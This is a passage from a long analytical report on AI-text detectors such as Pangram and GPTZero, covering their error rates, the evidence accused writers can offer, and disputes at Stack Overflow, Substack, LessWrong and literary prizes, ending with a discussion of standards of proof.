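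A good detector may lose much less than that. In their BFI working paper, Jabarian and Imas tested detectors under caps on false positives as strict as 1 in 10,000. Even under the strictest cap, Pangram missed only about 1 per cent of the texts from most models. GPTZero and Originality.AI did poorly under that cap but much better when it was loosened to 1 per cent. The free detector RoBERTa missed most AI-generated text under every cap. GPTZero's false positive rate was 0.7 per cent at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so a customer who raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would not have protected any more writers.

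The strictest cap was too strict for the data, however, because a detector could meet it only by flagging none of the 1,992 human-written passages as AI-written.

A detector can also exceed its intended false positive rate on new writers. Ozaman set the thresholds of five free detectors to give a false positive rate of 1 per cent on 391 Kazakh passages, so about four high-scoring passages determined each threshold. He calculates that the true rate after such a procedure could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.6 per cent. On new passages, four of the five detectors had false positive rates between 1.6 and 2.5 per cent.

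Meeting the cap doesn't guarantee that most flags are right, because the cap limits only the share of honest writers who are flagged, and the share of flags that are wrong also depends on the base rate. With a cap of 1 per cent and a base rate of 0.5 per cent, two thirds of the publisher's flags would still fall on innocent writers. If the publisher wants no more than 1 flag in 100 to fall on an innocent writer, and the detector catches 95 per cent of AI-generated texts, Bayes' rule gives a cap of about 1 in 2,000 when 5 per cent of the texts are AI-generated and about 1 in 21,000 when 0.5 per cent are. To be reasonably sure that a detector met the stricter cap, the publisher would have to run it on more than 60,000 human-written texts without a false flag.

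## How an accused writer can show who wrote the text

An accused writer can best answer a flag with evidence that doesn't depend on style, such as drafts, messages and typing records. Most of this evidence has to exist before the accusation.

### Version history

Google Docs keeps earlier versions of a document with the time of each, and so does Microsoft Word when it saves to Microsoft's online storage, so an accused writer may have a usable record without knowing it. Browser extensions such as Draftback can use this history to replay how the text was written. According to LibreTexts' *How can I protect myself against false accusations of using AI?*, a guide for students, some extensions also report the time spent and the passages pasted in, and a writer can install one after writing the document and still use it.

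A good version history shows false starts, abandoned paragraphs and sentences moved around over several days. This makes human authorship more likely, but the writer could still have been copying from a chatbot on a phone.

Retyping copied text may still leave signs in a keystroke record. *I never knew what Provena did* (Tran, Brown and Price, 2026) describes a university programming course in which a program called Provena recorded students' keystrokes. Earlier research on the course had found that most students whose work instructors considered highly suspicious had typed their code rather than pasted it. They stood out because they had spent little time on it and had worked from top to bottom with few changes. An honest writer typing up a handwritten draft would leave the same pattern.

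A document's edit history doesn't prove that a person was at the keyboard, because AI agents can now operate a word processor. In *Humanly*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on GPT-5.5 write short essays in their own online editor, which has the same name as the paper. Their software for detecting automated typing caught 17 of the 20 agent sessions and flagged none of the 17 human ones. With so few human sessions, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 16 per cent.

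### The timing of keystrokes

People who compose as they type tend to pause before difficult passages, while people who copy type more steadily. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) measures this as the correlation between the complexity of each piece of text and the length of the pause before it. The correlation is typically between 0.35 and 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. These figures come from different typing datasets, so part of the gap may reflect other differences between the datasets.

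Condrey then tested a classifier that used seven timing features, comparing essays by 4,971 writers with several kinds of copied or forged typing. Its AUC was 0.83, which means it had an 83% chance of ranking a random genuine session above a random false one. Guessing would give 50%.

That is too low to clear anyone. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that failed only 5 per cent of genuine writers would catch about 38 per cent of the false sessions. A pass would then multiply the odds of innocence by only about 1.5, because 95 per cent of genuine writers and 62 per cent of false sessions would pass. Condrey, who works for a vendor in this field, reports much better results against simple pasting, but a version history already reveals pasting.

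The method may also misjudge some groups. Condrey mentions slow typists and people with motor impairments, whose pauses may be unrelated to the text, and second-language writers, who may hesitate over words even while copying. People who dictate leave no keystrokes. An earlier study, *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024), distinguished genuine from AI-assisted writing under controlled conditions, but concluded that real-world use would need much more research.

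### Tools that record the writing

Grammarly Authorship, announced in August 2024, records where each part of a document came from. The writer switches it on in Google Docs or Word, and it produces a colour-coded report and a replay that the writer can share. The free version of Grammarly includes it.

For Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025), a blogger used Grammarly to record himself writing an ordinary post. Grammarly's report classified 95 per cent of the text as human-written, including 3 per cent with spelling and grammar corrections. It gave the writing time as 1 hour and 40 minutes, which was about right.

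He then had Google's Gemini write an essay and ran it through Grammarly's "Humanize" feature, which rewrites AI text to sound more human. The report's headline was "75% Typed by a Human", but according to the small print, none of the text had been typed and Grammarly's AI had rephrased it. A month later, Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) confirmed that Grammarly had fixed this and now counted such text as AI-generated or rephrased. Grammarly still labeled text that Gemini generated inside a Google document as "unknown". An editor reading one of these reports should look at the writing time and the replay before the headline percentage.

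Zhu and colleagues compared Humanly with seven other tools, using the companies' public documentation. All eight offered a replay, but only Humanly, Turnitin and Grammarly recorded the writer's use of AI assistance. Humanly also issues a digitally signed certificate, so a reader can check that nobody has altered certain parts of it. Zhu and colleagues say that the certificate "is not an authorship verdict", and the signature can't make the record complete. For example, Humanly can log that the writer left the window, but not what the writer looked at while away.

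These tools also reduce the writer's privacy. Grammarly says that Authorship is opt-in, and that it stores only data about text pasted into Google Docs and later anonymises that data. But anyone who receives a replay can see the sentences the writer deleted, which for a journalist might include the name of a confidential source. LibreTexts advises writers to check whether a tool's maker will sell their text or train AI on it.

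Tran and two colleagues, including Price, who designed Provena, surveyed the students who had used the program, and 73 of the 158 in the course gave usable answers. Only 22 per cent felt pressure from the recording, and 70 per cent would happily have kept using the program if it had no bugs. However, half worried that it might mistake their natural habits for cheating. One student feared being flagged for getting the code right the first time. Others saw the recording as protection in case somebody accused them. The instructors weren't using Provena to accuse anyone that term, so a freelancer whose income depends on the record might well feel more pressure than these students.

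### Pasted blocks and leftover phrases

A record of the writing process can be stronger evidence against a writer than for one. Gradual typing is consistent with an honest writer, but also with someone patiently retyping AI text. A thousand finished words pasted in at once, with no earlier draft anywhere, are much harder to explain if the writer is honest.

Text marked as pasted or unknown can have an innocent explanation. In the blogger's test, Grammarly marked his first sentence as "unknown" because he had drafted it in another program and pasted it in. Mills found in *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta* that an early version wrongly marked dictated text as pasted. Someone who writes each chapter in a separate file and then assembles the book will have a master document that is almost entirely pasted text.

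The writer can often prove such an explanation. If the thousand words came from another file, that file may have its own history. If the writer dictated them, a recording or a copy on the phone may survive. An editor should ask for this evidence before drawing a conclusion.

A leftover chatbot phrase, like the one *Marie Claire* Australia published, is nearly conclusive evidence that someone used a chatbot on the text. It doesn't show whether that person was the writer or an editor, or whether the chatbot wrote the text or checked its spelling.

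### Drafts, emails and metadata

A dated draft shows that some version of the text existed by that date. This is most valuable when the draft predates capable language models, as with the 2019 draft that Thélyson Orélien said he had written. For a recent text, a series of drafts is better than one because an accuser can see how sentences changed.

A file's date is weak evidence because it normally comes from the writer's own computer, and anyone can change the clock. Dates in Git, the program that Elizabeth Wolkovich used, have the same weakness unless a copy of the records went to an outside server at the time. Handwritten notes are laborious to fake, but they are hard to date and often show only that the writer planned the work.

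A draft that a novelist emailed to a friend in March is better evidence than the same draft on her laptop, because the friend has a copy too. Messages in which a writer answers an editor's questions about a paragraph also show the writer at work. The newspaper or publisher usually has the submitted draft, so it can check some things without asking the accused writer for anything.

Emails can also show what the rules were. The Texas A&M University Writing Center's *Protecting Against Accusations of Inappropriate AI Use* advises students to ask for an instructor's AI policy by email so that they have a record of the reply. A freelancer could do the same with a client. A reply that allows grammar checkers would be a good defence if the client later objected to the freelancer's use of one.

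File metadata can include the creation date, the software user's name and, in Word, the total editing time. Three hundred hours of editing is consistent with a novelist writing her own book, although the total doesn't distinguish composing from retyping. She may have a suspiciously low total, such as twelve minutes, only because she pasted the finished novel into a clean file for her publisher. An investigator therefore needs the working files as well as the submitted copy. Even the working files may contain traces of an AI tool, like those Boréal reported in Orélien's files, without showing what the tool did.

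### Earlier and supervised writing

Writing from before 2022 can show that someone could already write prose like the disputed text. The writer can also test the detector on it, though the result may count against them, as it did against Jonathan Alpert.

Writers who began their careers in 2023 have no such archive. Supervised writing is the nearest substitute. An employer could ask an accused copywriter to write ten short pieces in the office, without a chatbot, and then run the pieces through the detector that flagged the original. If the detector flagged six of them, its flag on the original would be very weak evidence that a chatbot wrote it.

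If the detector flagged none of the ten texts, that would count against the copywriter, but only mildly, because it could still be wrongly flagging as many as 26 per cent of that person's texts. People may also write more plainly when they are being watched. The method is useless for judging whether a novelist could have written a particular book over three years.

### Certificates of human authorship

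Several organisations offer authors a seal stating that a person wrote their book. The table gives the terms of three. The Authors Guild's terms come from its *Human Authored FAQ*, and the others come from *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, a survey by Writer Beware, a site that warns writers about bad deals.

| Seal | What the author must do | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Human Authored (Authors Guild) | Sign an agreement and prove their identity | Free for members, otherwise $10 a title |
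| The Authenticity Initiative | Make a pledge and have a genuine online presence | $50 a year |
| Verify My Writing | Get a "human score" of at least 95 from Pangram | Up to $90 for the scan, plus $10 for certificates |

The Guild's scheme began in January 2025 and opened to non-members in March 2026. By then over 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. The Guild allows grammar checkers that correct single words, but not AI that rewrites whole sentences. It permits brainstorming with AI only at a very high level. The Society of Authors runs a British version, which also relies on a signed declaration. Its rules on using AI for preparation appear looser, since *AI and Copyright*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, lists brainstorming and research among the permitted uses.

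The Guild doesn't check the text. In response to critics of this "honor system," it says that publishers also rely on authors' signed promises, and that an author who lies would be breaking the agreement and infringing a trademark. Writer Beware objects that readers who see the seal will assume somebody has verified the book.

A certificate adds little to an accused author's denial. The legal threat gives authors a reason to be honest, but the Guild says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated material, so it would need the same drafts, files or admissions as any other accuser to prove that an author had lied. A certificate can also increase the author's risk because, like a warranty in a publishing contract, it covers any AI that a freelance editor used on the manuscript.

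Verify My Writing relies on Pangram rather than on the author's honesty, so the writers who most need the seal, those whose books Pangram has wrongly flagged, can't get it.

### When the writer has no records

The organisers of the position-paper track at the 2026 NeurIPS conference explicitly put the burden of proof on authors. They had allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. NeurIPS (2026) reports that they rejected 178 submissions, normally without appeal. Of these, 77 had a Pangram score of at least 90 per cent. The other 101 met a lower score threshold and had another ground for suspicion, such as a statement by the author that they had not used AI.

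Another 123 submissions scored between 80 and 90 per cent. To save them, their authors had to supply an online version history with one checkpoint from before they used AI and another from just after the AI's most substantial edits. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result.

An author who had used no AI would have had no such checkpoints to show, although the organisers said they might consider an equivalent. The policy had asked authors to declare AI use at submission but hadn't told them to keep a version history, so anyone whose writing program didn't save one lacked that evidence through no fault of their own.

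The organisers argued that the research community shouldn't bear the burden of distinguishing more finely between responsible and irresponsible users of AI. Accusers can add that only the writer has the drafts. An editor can't search a novelist's laptop, and a dishonest writer with no duty to produce evidence could deny everything. This is a good argument against someone who claims to have drafts and refuses to show them, but it is much weaker against someone who never kept any.

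Producing a drafting record can be stronger evidence of innocence than failing to produce one is of guilt. Suppose, for illustration, that half of honest writers can produce a full record, and that a tenth of those who had AI write the text can fake one. Producing a record then multiplies the odds of innocence by 5, but failing to produce one multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.8 (90 per cent of the guilty fail, as do 50 per cent of the honest). If 90 per cent of honest writers could produce a record, failing to do so would multiply the odds of guilt by 9. So as more writers keep records to protect themselves, those who don't will look guiltier. The NeurIPS organisers expect an audit trail to become the default.

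That will be hardest on people who draft by hand or dictate, and on ghostwriters whose contracts forbid them to share a client's material. People who used a permitted AI tool have real traces of it in their files, so they must show that it did only what the rules allowed. Even good records help only if the accuser will look at them properly. Mark, the Ohio copywriter, lost his client even though he shared his Google Doc.

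Some writers try to avoid suspicion by changing their style. To Vima's *Writers Are Going to Extremes to Prove They Didn’t Use AI* describes a Brooklyn copywriter who adds exclamation marks and phrases like "hey yo, for real" to sound human. These changes may reassure readers, but they aren't evidence she can show a client who accuses her anyway.

### Asking the writer to explain the text

An accused writer who has no records of her work can still be interviewed about it. Texas A&M's writing centre tells students that someone who wrote a paper should be able to discuss its subject coherently and explain the reasoning. An editor can ask an accused essayist why she chose an example, or what she cut.

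Interviews can also reveal how somebody used AI, which a detector can't. Kate Gilgan described her own AI use in an interview with Harrison Dupré. But honest people forget why they wrote a sentence a year ago, and some are too nervous to explain themselves well to someone who may be about to fire them.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires everyone who submits a paper for 2027 to explain their work, to check whether they understand it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can now use AI to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or the field, and then can't answer questions about their own results. STOC lets authors use AI, but its *Call for Papers* requires them to disclose any substantive use.

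Each STOC submission needs a video, normally 20 to 30 minutes long, in which at least one author appears and explains the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Under the conference's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides and editing, but an author must give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

Every author has to make a video, so nobody has to be accused first. But reviewers can't ask follow-up questions during a recording, and an author could rehearse a script that a chatbot wrote. A live conversation would let reviewers ask those questions, though it would take far more of their time. The rule about poor talks could also hurt a mathematician who understands the proof but lectures badly.

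A test of understanding suits a conference that judges ideas and permits AI, but it is much less useful when the rule is that a person must write the words. Cath Ellis, the professor whose article the Sydney Morning Herald removed, could presumably have explained every argument in it, since according to her university the thinking was her own. Similarly, a novelist who planned a book in detail and let a model write the sentences could talk about the characters at length.

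## How accusations have divided writers, readers and platforms

The first big fight over AI accusations was a June 2023 strike by volunteer moderators on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They stopped work because the company that owns the site had taken away most of their power to act against suspected AI answers. By 2026, most protests came from people who feared being accused.

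### The Stack Overflow strike of 2023

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022, within days of the chatbot's release. Moderators enforced the ban by deleting answers and suspending users. At the end of May 2023, the company privately told moderators to stop removing answers just for being written by AI, except in very narrow circumstances.

Philippe Beaudette, Stack Overflow's vice president of community, defended the restriction in IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). The company had analysed tools for detecting ChatGPT and found an "alarmingly high rate of false positives". Beaudette said that suspensions of people who had posted little or nothing before had risen sharply while the tools were in use, and that some of those suspended had written their own questions and answers.

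The moderators objected that plausible but wrong answers would ruin the site, that the company had overruled its communities, and that its private instructions differed substantially from the version it published. Stack Overflow moderators also said that detectors had never been the main basis for their decisions and most or all of them didn't use detectors. If so, the detectors' error rate was weak evidence of how often the moderators were wrong.

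The rise in suspensions of newcomers could mean that moderators were driving out honest beginners, or that people were opening accounts to paste in ChatGPT's answers.

Beaudette called the strikers a small group, 22 per cent of moderators. A moderator known as Mithical replied that the 127 strikers included most, if not all, of the most active moderation teams.

The two sides reached an agreement on 2 August. In a post on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, Beaudette withdrew the policy as "obviously flawed" and apologised to moderators who felt its wording had accused them of racism. Under the interim rules, a report of AI use needed one "strong" sign or several "weak" ones. The company also listed signs it would not accept as grounds for action. Moderators didn't have to file their reasons each time, but had to be able to give them if staff asked.

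The moderators voted to keep the lists of signs secret because people who knew the signs could avoid them. But suspended users can hardly dispute a sign if they don't know it counted against them. Staff can at least review a moderator's decision, which is more protection than most freelancers have against a client. Any user can report an answer on a hunch, but the report only brings it to the attention of a moderator, who then judges it.

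The strike is poor evidence of what people thought about detection, because much of the anger was older. In *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) describe a company that had gradually stopped consulting its users and lost much of their trust in a 2019 dispute known as the "Monica incident". In *Reshaping platform governmentality*, Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues (2026) likewise study the strike as a power struggle between a platform's owners and its community.

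### Substack gives its readers a detector

In the summer of 2026, the newsletter platform Substack built the AI detector Pangram into its site, so any user could scan a post to see how much of it the software attributed to AI. Chris Best, Substack's chief executive, argued that content "made by no one" makes human voices harder to find. 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’* reports that many readers welcomed the feature but several writers were furious.

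Writers had different worries about being accused of using AI. Mack Collier, who writes a small newsletter, said that AI improved his posts and that he wouldn't apologise for using it. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter and writing coach, called detectors "notoriously, wildly inaccurate" and warned that a single false accusation could damage a reputation almost irreversibly. A perfect detector would remove the risk Lemee described, but it would also make it easier to criticise writers like Collier for using AI.

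Lemee's description fits some free detectors much better than it fits Pangram, but even a very good detector can put writers' reputations at risk. If readers used Pangram to scan a million human-written posts and its advertised false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 held, it would falsely flag about 100 of them.

Substack lets writers switch off detection on a post before or after publication, and remove scans they think are mistaken. The company says scans don't affect which posts people discover on the platform. A suspicious reader can still copy the text into Pangram's own website, and may take a disabled detector as an admission of AI use.

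Writers can also add a "How I make this" statement explaining their methods. Sam Illingworth, a professor whose newsletter compared the detector to a witch hunt, told 404 Media that he really liked this part. He objected to starting from suspicion, which he thinks leaves no room for a conversation between readers and authors.

CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) traces the partnership to Jasmine Sun, a technology writer who used to work at Substack. She repeatedly urged Substack's staff to work with Pangram and introduced Best to Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, in June. Spero told CJR that people doubt him because earlier detectors failed. He also complained that some Substack writers were spreading false claims that Pangram uses a lot of water and "vacuums up" their data.

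### Volunteers, WIRED and the search for a real error

The volunteers who scan newspapers with Pangram had their biggest successes that summer. Ruberry reports that by early September, people were crediting the detector with exposing AI use at the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal and with helping to end a lucrative book deal.

Some of these discoveries involved much less than a ghostwritten article. In August, Pangram flagged an opinion piece by a Berkeley mathematics professor as partly AI-assisted. *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the professor said she had used AI only to edit the piece, which is consistent with the label. The flag drew attention because her article was about falling standards among students, and readers can reasonably disagree about whether AI editing makes her a hypocrite.

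WIRED published an article about Pangram in September, and critics complained that it gave no concrete example of a Pangram error. The complaint is fair, since nobody can check a general warning. But a convincing example is hard to produce, because it requires proof that a person wrote the flagged text.

Whitcomb recounts two alleged errors by Pangram that later looked doubtful. Spero accused one X user of doctoring a screenshot of Pangram's results, and the post has since disappeared. Another user said Pangram had flagged her papers from 2016 and earlier, but didn't link to one when Spero asked. Someone else traced her screenshot to an abstract of about 200 words, which Whitcomb implies was written much later.

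Whitcomb chose these cases to mock Pangram's critics, so they don't show that most complaints are false. But deBoer documented a specific failure, Pangram's contradictory verdicts on his Coates passage, and linked to its reports.

### LessWrong's automated rejections

LessWrong, a forum for long essays on reasoning and AI, goes further than Substack by using a detector to decide what to publish. Its 2025 rules barred first-time writers from using any AI text but let established users include it if they edited it heavily. The moderators later admitted they had enforced the rules mostly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently" on existing ones.

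Under the 2026 policy, the site automatically rejects a post that scores above a threshold, whether its author is new or established. The moderators also said they would lower the threshold. The policy still allows AI text, but authors must put it in a block labelled with the model's name. This rule covers text that a model wrote and a person edited, or that a person wrote and a model substantially edited. Authors don't need to label text if they used AI only for research or light editing.

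The moderators' main reason for the rule is that they see an essay as testimony about what its author believes, which has little to do with the quality of AI prose. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, it is a bad answer to say that a model wrote the sentence and the author isn't that confident. AI editing can cause the same problem when it adds or removes a "probably" without the author noticing.

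Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, objected that the rule seemed to cover several of his most popular posts. He often dictates a draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose in his style, and then edits the result. He said he would have broken the rule or published those posts elsewhere rather than label them as AI-written. The moderators told him the posts were fine. One had noticed that they scored 0.0 on the site's detector, and suggested that a high Pangram score was part of what determined whether a text needed a label.

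That answer was sensible in Nanda's case, but if a low detector score helps to show that the AI editing was light enough, the score partly defines the rule it is used to enforce. Two authors could work in the same way and be treated differently because one used a model that left fewer traces.

In December 2026, a disputed automated rejection on LessWrong started another argument about Pangram. Spero conceded that the detector can make mistakes, but that doesn't mean this rejection was wrong.

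LessWrong's standard rejection notice includes the heading "Not obviously not Language Model". The wording is clumsy but accurate, because the site rejects text that isn't clearly human and doesn't have to show that the author lied. An honest newcomer may still take it as an accusation, and the notice has a passage for people who didn't use a model and think the rejection was a mistake.

Ruby, who helps run the site, had already tested the detector, partly because some rejected users said they hadn't used AI. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026) describes running 1,226 pre-2020 passages by 658 authors through Pangram. Ruby picked passages that seemed likely to fool it, hoping to win a bounty that Spero had advertised. Pangram didn't label any of them as AI-written or AI-assisted.

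There were no errors in 1,226 passages, so the true error rate on such writing is probably below about 1 in 400. Ruby also sampled 80 posts by new users and 80 by established users from each year. In 2026, Pangram flagged 74 per cent of the new users' posts and 6 per cent of the established users' posts, up from 16 and 3 per cent in 2024.

Nearly all of those flags on new users are correct, unless Pangram is far less accurate on their writing than it was on the work of the site's old authors. But newcomers in 2026 may well write differently, and some will have picked up phrases from chatbots. The site is also likely to wrongly reject a few submissions if it gets enough of them.

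Other communities give the score less power. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site about effective altruism, decided in July to label posts automatically by their Pangram scores. VeryFinePrint uses Pangram to choose which books to examine in a small romance community struggling with unlabelled AI works.

| Community | What a high score leads to | What a false flag costs an honest author |
|---|---|---|
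| Substack | A percentage that the reader who ran the scan can see | Readers' trust, unless the author can win it back |
| EA Forum | An automatic label on the post | A misleading label |
| LessWrong | Automatic rejection | Publication, unless a moderator reverses the decision |
| VeryFinePrint's romance community | A closer look by the organiser | Possibly nothing, if the closer look clears the book |

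### The arguments for and against detection

Opponents of AI are on both sides of the dispute. Reijers (2026), in *Pangram Overreach and the Context of Truth-finding*, points out that some support Pangram, itself an AI system, because it catches AI text, while others consider it unreliable and biased.

Spero argues that a newsletter isn't worth reading if its author didn't bother to write it. Whitcomb doesn't mind reading AI prose and thinks a machine-written masterpiece would still be a masterpiece, but he objects to people presenting AI writing as their own, which he calls fraud. On this view, detection also benefits honest writers, because they compete for readers and prizes with people who can produce a book in a week.

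Whether undisclosed AI use deceives anyone depends on what readers expect. Westenberg, in *The AI writing witchhunt is idiotic*, cites Alexandre Dumas, whose collaborator Auguste Maquet wrote substantial parts of *The Three Musketeers* without his name appearing on the cover. Maquet sued in 1858 and won money, but the court ruled that Dumas was the sole author. The collaboration was hardly a secret, since a pamphlet had accused Dumas of running a "novel factory" as early as 1845, and people kept reading him. The comparison shows that readers can accept a good deal of uncredited help, but not that someone who buys a debut novel in 2026 expects a model to have written it.

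Reijers cites AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's objection that accusers "weaponize" detectors' supposed ability to find the truth, and illustrates it with two versions of a story in which a parent writes a very accurate program for catching exam cheats. In the first, the parent gives the program to a teacher, who talks to the class and solves the problem. In the second, the parent becomes obsessed and starts checking schools all over the world, including in countries the parent knows nothing about.

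The example is a good argument for leaving decisions to people who know the situation, but those people don't always want to investigate. Readers had doubts about *Shy Girl* long before Hachette acted, and Hachette made a decision only after a newspaper asked questions.

Emily Bender argues that a detector's accuracy over thousands of test texts is a poor guide to whether any one result is correct. She also thinks it is too easy to build software that looks like a solution because it produces a score. She would have preferred a law requiring AI companies to watermark their output with a hidden statistical signal, with large penalties for those that don't. CJR reports that Claude now adds a watermark to its text. That could help identify Claude's text, but a missing watermark wouldn't clear a writer who might have used another model.

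Westenberg refuses to use detectors on other people's work. She argues that a false accusation can end a career and harm a person's mental health, while missing an AI-assisted book leaves only "a book sitting on a shelf". She objects to strangers investigating writers online, though not to publishers or prizes asking writers to promise they haven't used AI. She thinks some of these strangers do it for attention. A YouTube video calling *Shy Girl* "AI slop" got 1.2 million views, while the book had sold about 1,800 copies in Britain.

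Some of her evidence is weak. She says OpenAI's 2023 detector was worse than a coin toss because it caught so few AI-written texts. But it flagged human-written texts much less often, whereas a coin would flag both equally often. She also says nobody can reliably recognise AI prose, although the frequent ChatGPT users tested by Russell and colleagues recognised it very well.

Her comparison of harms doesn't depend on those claims, but it leaves out some of the people who lose when AI use goes undetected, such as the writer who came second for a prize, or the editors at *Clarkesworld* who had to close to submissions. Still, those losses are usually spread over many people, while a false accusation falls on one person, who may never recover from it. That is a strong reason to keep suspicions private until there is good evidence, though a weaker reason to avoid checking altogether.

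### Who gets checked

Critics of detection say accusers target Black and immigrant writers. People often respond by citing Pangram's low error rate, but a detector that is equally accurate for everyone can still expose one group to far more false accusations if accusers check that group's writing far more often.

Suppose 100 writers in each of two groups of 1,000 secretly use AI, and accusers check 500 people in the first group and 50 in the second. A perfect detector would expose about 50 people in the first group and 5 in the second. The public would see ten times as many scandals in the first group and might conclude that its members cheat more. If the detector sometimes made mistakes, the first group would also face about ten times as many false accusations.

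The main evidence of selective checking is the case of Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-born novelist accused by a group around the columnist Samuel Fitoussi. De Vignemont notes that Fitoussi had written a book called *Woke Fiction*, and that Orélien's sympathetic novel about migration had led even a mayor often associated with the far right to rethink his view of migrants. She argues that the accusers stood to gain politically from discrediting Orélien. Stephanie Lamy, who researches online influence operations, told her she wasn't surprised that Pangram's first French target was a Black immigrant. Fitoussi denies that politics motivated the group.

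The Goncourt jury scanned the other novels on its list only after the accusation, and its president didn't name those with some flagged text. Their authors escaped public scrutiny, though a trace of flagged text is very different from a score of almost 100 per cent.

In *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?*, Chakrabarty (2026) concedes that the writers in several of the year's book scandals are of the same race, and finds this uncomfortable. His list leaves out the newspaper cases, in which readers also accused a billionaire investor and a Harvard professor. It also includes only scandals, so it can't show how many writers of any background the accusers checked and cleared.

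Chakrabarty, who describes himself as a brown man raised in India, replies that he knows of no research showing racial bias in the best current detectors. He dismisses the 2023 study of second-language writers, saying it predates Pangram and GPTZero. In fact GPTZero came out that January, but he is right that the study's results are a poor guide to detectors in 2026. He also reports that Pangram classified two stories Simbarashe Kundizeza wrote before ChatGPT as entirely human, so Kundizeza's older style alone doesn't trigger the detector.

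He then argues that a racist detector would flag most, if not all, African books. That standard is too demanding, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1 in 100 African books and 1 in 10,000 American books would be badly biased and still pass his test. This evidence also doesn't cover who gets checked.

He also argues that racism can consist of holding people of colour to a lower standard. An editor who ignored strong evidence against a Black novelist for fear of looking racist would be doing that. Bender worries instead that publishers and readers make Black authors prove their credibility to an impossible standard, and use software to make the demand look objective. Checking every writer by the same procedure would address both concerns.

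Scanning every entry for a prize comes close to scrutinizing writers equally, as does Semafor's check of all the guest opinion articles that three newspapers published over a month. But somebody still has to choose which prize to scan. A scan of every winner of the Caine Prize for African writing would treat the winners equally but check only African writers. To measure selective scrutiny, researchers would need a record of everything the accusers scanned, including the texts that weren't flagged as AI-written. The accusers don't appear to have published one.

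### What writers and readers do differently

The best evidence that writers change their behaviour comes from Stack Overflow. *Unraveling the Impact* compares answers there with posts on Reddit before and after Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT. It subtracts the change on Reddit from the change on Stack Overflow to remove trends that affected both sites equally. Stack Overflow users started to write their answers differently after the ban. But this could mean that they had stopped using ChatGPT or that they had begun to disguise its output, and the ban may have affected people who had never used it.

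The Observation Deck's *The revolt of the reader* (2026) cites a survey by Cynthia Dunlop in which 78 per cent of 668 software developers said they stop reading immediately when they detect a language model. Respondents may have felt more strongly than most developers, and they may not act as they say they do. But if the figure is even roughly right, a writer suspected of using AI can lose most of an audience without anyone making an accusation or finding out whether the suspicion was correct.

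This gives people a reason to hide even permitted AI use. The EA Forum used to ask authors to disclose AI assistance. Its moderators had the impression, which they had not measured, that some people added unnecessary disclosures when they had used AI only for research or not at all, while others posted low-effort AI text under a note claiming that they had substantially edited it. The forum switched to automatic labels partly because disclosures seemed least useful on the posts where readers most needed them.

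Evidence about honest writers is mostly anecdotal. Alex Kirshner, who writes for Slate and uses AI, worries that he has begun to absorb the way a chatbot thinks. The Week quotes him saying that he runs his work through Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences to satisfy "this new integrity god". deBoer bought a Pangram licence to answer his accuser because he knew his word alone wouldn't convince other people.

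If many writers check their work with Pangram before publishing, as Kirshner does, detectors will gradually become less useful. People who use AI can run the same check and revise until Pangram no longer flags their text, so a clean score will be weaker evidence that a person wrote it. Honest writers who don't check will be the most likely to publish something that Pangram wrongly flags.

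## Standards of proof and reasonable-person tests

The Académie Goncourt dropped Thélyson Orélien's novel partly because of a Pangram score, while the Caine Prize organisers apparently let Simbarashe Kundizeza keep his prize despite a similar score. Two decision-makers can agree on the likelihood that a writer used AI and still decide differently if one requires more certainty before acting. Courts have names for these degrees of certainty, and a short calculation helps to decide which one to require.

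### How sure a decision-maker should be

Civil courts in Britain and the United States decide most disputes on the balance of probabilities, so a claim succeeds if it is more likely to be true than false. Criminal courts convict only when the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. American courts also use an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, for some accusations of fraud. None of these standards has an official percentage, but American judges who put figures on them tend to choose about 75 per cent for clear and convincing evidence and about 90 per cent for reasonable doubt.

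Suppose an editor thinks that a writer is guilty with probability *p*. Let *a* be the harm of a wrongful finding against an innocent writer, and *b* the harm of letting a guilty one off. If the editor finds against the writer, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *a*. If the editor clears the writer, it is *p* × *b*. Finding against the writer is the less harmful choice when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, which means

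*p* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

| Harm of a wrongful finding, compared with a missed one | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 3 times as great | 75% |
| 10 times as great | 91% |
| 99 times as great | 99% |

The third row matches the old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If the editor's probabilities are accurate, a threshold of 91 per cent means that at most 9 per cent of the people found guilty are innocent. The actual share will be lower because many cases clear the threshold easily.

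The client described earlier could replace a freelancer for $100 and feared losing $5,000. That client was using this formula with *a* = 100 and *b* = 5,000, which gives a threshold of 2 per cent. If the client also counted the $20,000 of income that the freelancer would lose, *a* would be 20,100 and the threshold would be 80 per cent.

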